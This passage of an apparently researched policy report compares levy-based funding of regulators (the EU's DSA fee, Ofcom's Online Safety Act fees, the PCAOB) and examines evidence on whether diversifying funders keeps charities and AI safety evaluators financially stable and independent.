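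Meta and TikTok did not get their money back. The court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgment became final, while the Commission corrected its method. It reasoned that immediate refunds could leave the Commission without the means to supervise anyone. A regulator funded by a levy therefore faces something like a clawback risk, because it may have to return money it has already spent. The court protected the Commission only because it had found nothing wrong with the duty to pay.

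The Commission said the ruling required only a "formal correction", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). It has nevertheless appealed. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment* dates the appeal in Meta's case to 20 November 2025. Until the appeals are decided, the judgments are not final and the 12 months do not begin.

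The Commission had apparently not replaced the method by the following summer. On 13 August 2026, *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, 2026) described the lack of a clear way to count users as a problem for smaller services too, because the count also determines whether the Commission supervises them. By then there were eleven court cases over the fees. In the newest, Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and the adult site Stripchat challenge the use of group-wide profits as well as the user figures (MLex, *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee*, 2026). If they win on profits, the Commission would have to change who pays, a much bigger correction than moving an annex.

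### Ofcom's fees

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act of 2023, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful material. The UK government's *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act* says that industry, rather than the taxpayer, should pay the whole cost of this regulation.

Companies pay Ofcom a fee if their worldwide revenue from regulated services is at least £250 million a year and at least £10 million of it comes from the United Kingdom. Ofcom sets the rate by dividing its costs by the combined revenue of all liable companies, then charges each company that percentage of its own revenue. It expects a rate of 0.02% to 0.03%, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act fees regime kicks off* (2026). A company with £250 million in revenue would pay £50,000 to £75,000,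 and one with £10 billion would pay £2 million to £3 million.

The two levies treat loss-making companies very differently:

| | Digital Services Act | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Services with about 45 million monthly EU users | Companies with £250 million in worldwide revenue and £10 million in UK revenue |
| How regulators divide the cost | By users, up to 0.05% of worldwide profit | By revenue, at an expected 0.02% to 0.03% |
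| A large company that makes a loss | Pays nothing | Pays the same rate as the others |
| Money left over | Reduces a later year's fees | Carries over to the next year |

Ofcom's revenue-based method avoids Meta's objection and the need to estimate how many people use each service. Revenue is also harder than profit to reduce through accounting choices. But the method ignores risk, so a small forum with dangerous content may need a lot of supervision and pay nothing, while a large, well-run marketplace pays millions.

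The British levy has been slow to start. Ofcom could not charge anyone until ministers had set the threshold and its own charging principles were in force. In November 2025 the technology secretary accepted Ofcom's proposed threshold and its plan to make 2026/27 the first charging year (Kendall (2025), in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*). Companies had until 11 April 2026 to report their 2024 revenue, according to Ofcom's *Statement of Charging Principles*.

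Mondaq's *Online safety regime fees and penalties consultation* reported during the consultation that Ofcom planned to send the first invoices in the third quarter of 2026. Ofcom could set the final rate only after it had the revenue figures, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. The first charging year began about two and a half years after the Online Safety Act became law, so Ofcom needed other money to build its enforcement capacity in the meantime.

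### What a levy could not protect at the American audit regulator

American audit regulation has relied on a levy for much longer. Until 2002, the accounting profession funded the Public Oversight Board, which oversaw auditors. In 2000, the profession refused to pay for a review of whether audit firms were independent of their clients, the kind of withdrawal a levy should prevent.

After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act funds the board through a compulsory fee, so the board does not have to ask the firms for money or wait for Congress to provide it. Companies listed on American stock markets pay most of the fee, in proportion to their market value. Audit firms supply very little of the PCAOB's income.

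The arrangement worked for two decades as far as the payers were concerned. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, appoints the PCAOB's board and must approve its budget every year. In July 2025, under a new SEC chairman, the head of the PCAOB left at the SEC's request. The SEC then approved a 2026 budget about 9% below the previous year's, although no company had refused to pay. The levy raises whatever total the SEC approves, so the cut reduced companies' bills.

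Congress also came close to abolishing the PCAOB. In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that would have moved the board's work to the SEC and ended the fee. Senators dropped this provision after the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that it did not belong in a budget bill that could pass with a simple majority. The fee played no part in saving the PCAOB, which Congress could still abolish through an ordinary bill.

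A levy thus protects a regulator from the companies that pay the levy and from yearly competition for tax money, but offers little protection from whoever approves the total or can repeal the law. The DSA fee has a similar weakness because the Commission estimates its own costs. A future Commission that wanted less enforcement could submit a smaller estimate, and the platforms that pay the fee would probably not object.

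### Whether regulators grow close to the companies that pay them

The usual objection to levies is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. The evidence suggests that capture depends more on whether the payers can take their money elsewhere or bargain over it than on whether the industry pays the regulator's salaries.

The Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised American savings banks, is the best example of the danger. Fees from the banks funded the office, and a bank could switch to another regulator by changing its legal form, so the office had a reason to please them. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to it in 2007, shortly before the financial crisis. Several of the lenders it supervised collapsed or had to be rescued, and Congress abolished the office in 2010. Regulators with different funding also missed the crisis, so lax supervision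 had other causes too, but few of those regulators had to compete for the companies they supervised.

Companies that have to fund their regulator can still influence it by bargaining over the terms. The US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies for reviewing new medicines since 1992, and every five years it negotiates the terms with the industry, including how quickly it should finish its reviews. Faster reviews help patients as well as companies, but the negotiations give companies a regular chance to shape how their regulator works. Neither the DSA nor the Online Safety Act gives platforms that chance.

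The Commission's record so far shows little sign of capture. By the end of 2025 it had opened 19 formal proceedings against large platforms, and in December 2026 it issued its preliminary finding against Meta, one of the largest payers, over scam advertisements. The eleven lawsuits over the fees also do not suggest a close relationship with the platforms. The Commission's first fine went to X, which had paid almost nothing in the first year, but one fine is too few to show whether it favours companies that pay more.

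Companies can also form close ties with a regulator without paying it. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB who brought or obtained confidential lists of audits the regulator planned to inspect, and in 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million. The prospect of a better-paid job led to the leaks, and it would have existed however the PCAOB was funded. Tax-funded bodies face the same temptation. CAISI takes no fees from AI companies, yet its government has told it to act as their contact and to defend them against foreign rules.

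### A levy that reaches an AI company

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, which brings OpenAI into the fee system. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

OpenAI may not pay much for some time. The fee applies to a service only from four months after its designation, so ChatGPT's share for 2026 covers about a day at most. Its first full fee is due at the end of 2027, and the cap for that year depends on OpenAI's profit in 2026. If OpenAI reports a loss, as it has in the past, it will owe nothing. Google and Meta, its competitors in AI, would then pay most of the cost of supervising ChatGPT.

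The fee also pays for only one kind of oversight. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. The Commission can use the money to examine whether that service spreads illegal content or harms minors, whereas the British and American institutes test what an attacker could do with a model.

The proposals to strengthen CAISI rely on taxes, but a levy on industry could in principle raise the $100 million a year that Obernolte thinks CAISI needs. At Ofcom's upper rate of 0.03%, the companies paying it would need combined revenue of about $333 billion. Google's parent company alone exceeds that if all its revenue counts, but specialised AI developers have far less revenue, so lawmakers would have to decide whether Google's advertising revenue should help pay for testing AI models. They would also do better to base the levy on revenue, as Ofcom does, than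 on profit, because a developer can build a dangerous model years before it makes a profit.

The EU charges large technology companies a levy under the DSA, but in July 2025 the Commission had no plans for a fee under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest of them, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*. Supporters of such a fee had pointed to the DSA levy as a model, but that levy was already being challenged in court.

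## Does having more funders make an organisation safer?

A levy is dependable because the payers cannot legally stop paying. Charities and volunteer projects cannot compel anyone to fund them, so the usual advice to them is to find more funders.

### What the arithmetic promises

Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. An organisation with one funder then has a 10% chance of losing everything. If it has four equal funders who decide independently, it loses at least half its income only when two or more leave in the same year:

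1 − 0.9⁴ − (4 × 0.1 × 0.9³) = 0.052, or about 5%

However, the organisation with four funders has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, chance of losing at least one in a given year, so it will have a gap to fill about one year in three. Both organisations lose an average of 10% of their income a year, but the one with four funders tends to have smaller, more frequent losses, which are easier to survive. With six months' costs in reserve, it can operate for six months if it loses all its income, but for 24 months if it loses a quarter.

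The protection depends on how large the funders are and whether they leave for the same reasons:

| Funders | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing at least half of income | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Four equal, independent | 34% | 5.2% | 0.01% |
| One giving 70% and three giving 10%, independent | 34% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Four equal, half of the risk shared | 23% | 6.5% | 5% |
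| Four equal, always leaving together | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Twelve equal, independent | 72% | 0.05% | Almost zero |

The 70% case is the hypothetical evaluator from the start of the report. Its three small funders together supply only 30% of its income, so they don't reduce its 10% chance of losing at least half of that income.

In the shared-risk case, a single event such as a stock market crash has a 5% chance of driving away all four funders at once. Each funder also has its own reasons to leave, which bring its total risk to 10%. The chance of losing all four is about 500 times as high as it would be if the funders' decisions were independent.

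Adding more funders of the same kind would not help much. If n equal funders have a correlation of ρ between their decisions, their combined income is only as steady as that from this many independent funders:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation in the shared-risk case is about 0.47, so four funders are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and twenty are equivalent to 2.0. The limit, however many funders there are, is 1 ÷ 0.47, or about 2.1. Several large AI safety funders whose wealth depends on AI shares could therefore protect a grantee much less than their number suggests.

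### Steadier income, until a recession

Most research on charities counts types of income, such as donations, grants and fees, rather than individual funders. The best-known study, *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (Carroll and Stater, 2009), supports the usual advice. It found that American nonprofits had steadier income if they relied more equally on earnings, investments and contributions. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*, the study covered almost 300,000 organisations from 1991 to 2003, and an organisation's size mattered more than its mix of income.

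William Foster of Bridgespan told the magazine that the first 5% or 10% of diversification mattered most in that study. This may partly reflect how the concentration index works. Moving from a single source to a 90/10 split cuts the index from 1 to 0.82, while moving from 60/40 to 50/50 cuts it only from 0.52 to 0.50. If a model assumes that income becomes steadier in proportion to the fall in the index, most of the benefit will always appear to come from the first small source.

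The benefit may also disappear when organisations most need it. Choi (2025), in *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility*, followed 10,661 American nonprofits from 2004 to 2012. Those with more varied income had steadier income before the 2008 recession, but Choi found no significant benefit during the recession or in the three years after it. A likely reason is that many types of income fall together in a crisis.

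Even in good years, the benefit of diversification was small. The average organisation's income differed from its expected level by 1.06% on a logarithmic scale, which is roughly 17% of income for a charity that receives $10 million a year. In a version of the analysis that treated 2004 to 2007 as the good years, moving from the least to the most diversified funding reduced the difference by 0.156 percentage points, or about 2.5% of that charity's income.

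For 2008 and 2009, Choi reports a figure of +0.108 in the same version and reads it as evidence that diversification had become harmful. But in Choi's equation, this figure appears to be a change from the earlier effect. If so, the total effect in those years was −0.048, and diversification had lost most of its small benefit but had not become harmful.

Nonprofits with a larger share of government grants had steadier income during that recession, when the federal government was providing emergency money. But in 2025 the government closed its aid agency, USAID, and made deep cuts elsewhere, so a charity funded by several federal agencies could have lost more than one funder at once.

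### Growth and survival

Organisations that want to grow may do better to concentrate their funding. Foster and Fine (2007), in *How Nonprofits Get Really Big*, identified 144 American nonprofits, excluding hospitals and colleges, that had been founded since 1970 and had reached $50 million in annual revenue. Of the 110 with solid financial data, about 90% had one dominant type of funding, which supplied just over 90% of their income on average. Chikoto and Neely (2014), in *Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity*, also found that concentration was associated with financial growth in American tax data from 1998 to 2003.

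Foster and Fine's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they studied only organisations that had succeeded. Suppose 1,000 nonprofits concentrate on one type of income and another 1,000 diversify. Nine of the concentrated ones become very large and 400 close, while one of the diversified ones becomes very large and 200 close. Nine of the ten very large nonprofits would then be concentrated, much as Foster and Fine found, even though concentrated nonprofits had closed twice as often. Bridgespan has since found that most nonprofits of any size depend on one main type of income, so concentration does little to distinguish the very large ones from the rest.

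*Financial Resilience, Income Dependence and Organisational Survival in UK Charities* (Green, Ritchie and colleagues, 2021) compared 50 British charities that had closed by 2015 with 103 that were still operating. At first, charities with concentrated income seemed more likely to close. But after adjusting for how much income came from grants and donations, the estimated effect of concentration was almost two thirds smaller and no longer statistically significant.

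Dependence on grants predicted closure better. The closed charities had received about 60% of their income from grants, on average, and the survivors less than 25%. Green and colleagues suggest that a charity with steady grants may not learn to find other income, and so be poorly prepared when the grants end. They found the closed charities through news articles, so their small sample may contain too many that failed dramatically. Still, the result is a warning for AI safety groups, many of which rely almost entirely on grants. A second foundation would give such a group another funder but leave it just as dependent on grants.

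Reserves mattered too, at least for large charities. About 85% of the large charities that closed had assets worth six months' income or less, compared with about 45% of all surviving charities. Some of those assets were buildings or other property that a charity could not quickly turn into cash, so usable reserves were smaller.

### Why the studies disagree

Green and colleagues summarise two 2019 reviews that pooled earlier research. Hung and Hager combined 40 analyses and found a small but statistically significant advantage for diversified organisations. Lu, Lin and Wang combined 23 papers and found that concentration had a negligible effect on financial vulnerability and was associated with greater financial capacity.

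Results vary widely around such averages. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* reports that diversification harmed the finances of 11,335 American emergency organisations between 2003 and 2020. *Revenue diversification or revenue concentration* also reports harm among 372 Chinese social enterprises, but total income more than offset it.

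The findings differ partly because researchers measure different outcomes. An organisation can grow quickly on one type of income and still be in danger of losing it, so Carroll and Stater's finding on steadiness does not contradict Chikoto and Neely's finding on growth. The type of income also matters. In *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility*, Mayer and colleagues (2014) questioned the usual assumption that charities must always accept lower income in exchange for steadiness. Replacing donations with fees may have a different effect from replacing them with investment income, which can collapse in a market crash, but both changes count the same in a concentration index.

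The results also depend on how many categories researchers divide income into. Chikoto and colleagues note that the link between concentration and growth became more positive as Chikoto and Neely moved from three categories to four and then thirteen.

Foster and Fine's advice to concentrate on one type of income is compatible with having several funders. One of their examples is Population Services International, a health charity that got more than 90% of its income from USAID when its revenue was about $4 million. By the time its revenue passed $200 million, most of its income still came from governments, but its funders included Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and the United Nations. It had hardly diversified on an index of income types, although it had become far less dependent on one patron.

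Leaving out failed organisations can distort studies of ordinary charities as well as studies of very large ones. Choi kept only organisations that had reported in at least seven of the nine years. If charities with concentrated funding were more likely to collapse early in the recession, many of them would be missing from the data, and diversification would look less useful than it was.

### What many funders cost

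Every additional funder takes up staff time. If each one requires 100 hours a year for applications, meetings and reports, twelve funders would take 1,200 hours, about two thirds of a full-time employee's year. A single funder giving the same total would take 100. An organisation with twelve funders would also lose at least one of them in about seven years out of ten, and finding replacements would take more time.

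Hung and Hager explain in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health* that an organisation good at asking the public for donations is not necessarily good at writing grant applications or selling services. Government contracts often have the highest administrative costs. A contract may also pay less than the work costs, so the organisation has to cover the difference with money it could have spent freely. The contract would then leave it with less freedom to choose its work, even though its total income had risen.

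New income can also displace old income, an effect called crowd-out. In Hung and Hager's example, a museum makes $15 selling a visitor a book but loses a $150 donation because the visitor feels he has already contributed. Similarly, a foundation may decide that a safety group with a large new government contract no longer needs its grant.

These costs suggest having only a modest number of funders. *Truth or Consequences*, in Nonprofit Quarterly, found that some variety of funding was good for nonprofits but that too much could raise costs and complicate operations. In the arithmetic above, going from one funder to four roughly halves the chance of losing at least half the income. Going from four to twelve cuts that chance from about 5% to 0.05%, but a small organisation might get more protection by spending the extra staff time on building reserves.

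A small extra source of funding can still be valuable if it comes with few conditions. The Metropolitan Boston Housing Partnership got less than 1% of its income from unrestricted gifts, but its director told Foster and Fine that this money paid for prevention work the government did not fund. A safety group could use a similar sum to start a project its main patron disliked.

### When the funders are the ones under scrutiny

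These findings apply only partly to an evaluator that tests its funders' AI models, or a review board that criticises the company paying for it. Good work usually pleases an ordinary charity's donors, but an evaluator may lose a funder because it did its job well. The chance that a funder leaves therefore depends on what the evaluator finds, rather than staying fixed at 10%.

Having several funders can make it easier to publish bad news about one of them. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of withdrawing its funding after a damaging report about it. If that company is the only funder, the expected loss is half the evaluator's income. If it is one of four equal funders and the others stay, the expected loss is an eighth. But if the report criticises something all four companies do, such as releasing models after too little testing, each might have a 50% chance of leaving. The expected loss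 would then be half the evaluator's income, as with a single funder, so four funders with the same interest offer much less protection than the index suggests.

More funders can make an evaluator less independent. An evaluator funded equally by two foundations has a concentration index of 0.5. If an AI company starts giving the same amount as each foundation, the index falls to 0.33, but a third of the evaluator's income now comes from a company it may have to criticise. METR refuses such money, which keeps its pool of funders smaller, but for an evaluator the trade-off is probably worthwhile.

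Hung and Hager count autonomy among the benefits of diversification, because no single funder controls an organisation that has several. They leave open whether answering to many funders is better than answering to one. Ruby Central lost Sidekiq's sponsorship over its choice of a conference speaker. An organisation with more sponsors has more people who might object to any decision, and whether that makes it more cautious depends on how much it would lose if one of them left.

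The research on charities helps little here because it measures income, growth and survival, and an organisation that never criticised its funders might do well on all three. To test independence, researchers would have to compare how often organisations with one funder and those with several publish findings that hurt a funder, allowing for how many such findings there were to make. Few organisations evaluate the leading AI companies from outside, so for now researchers would have to make this comparison in older fields, such as auditing or drug testing.
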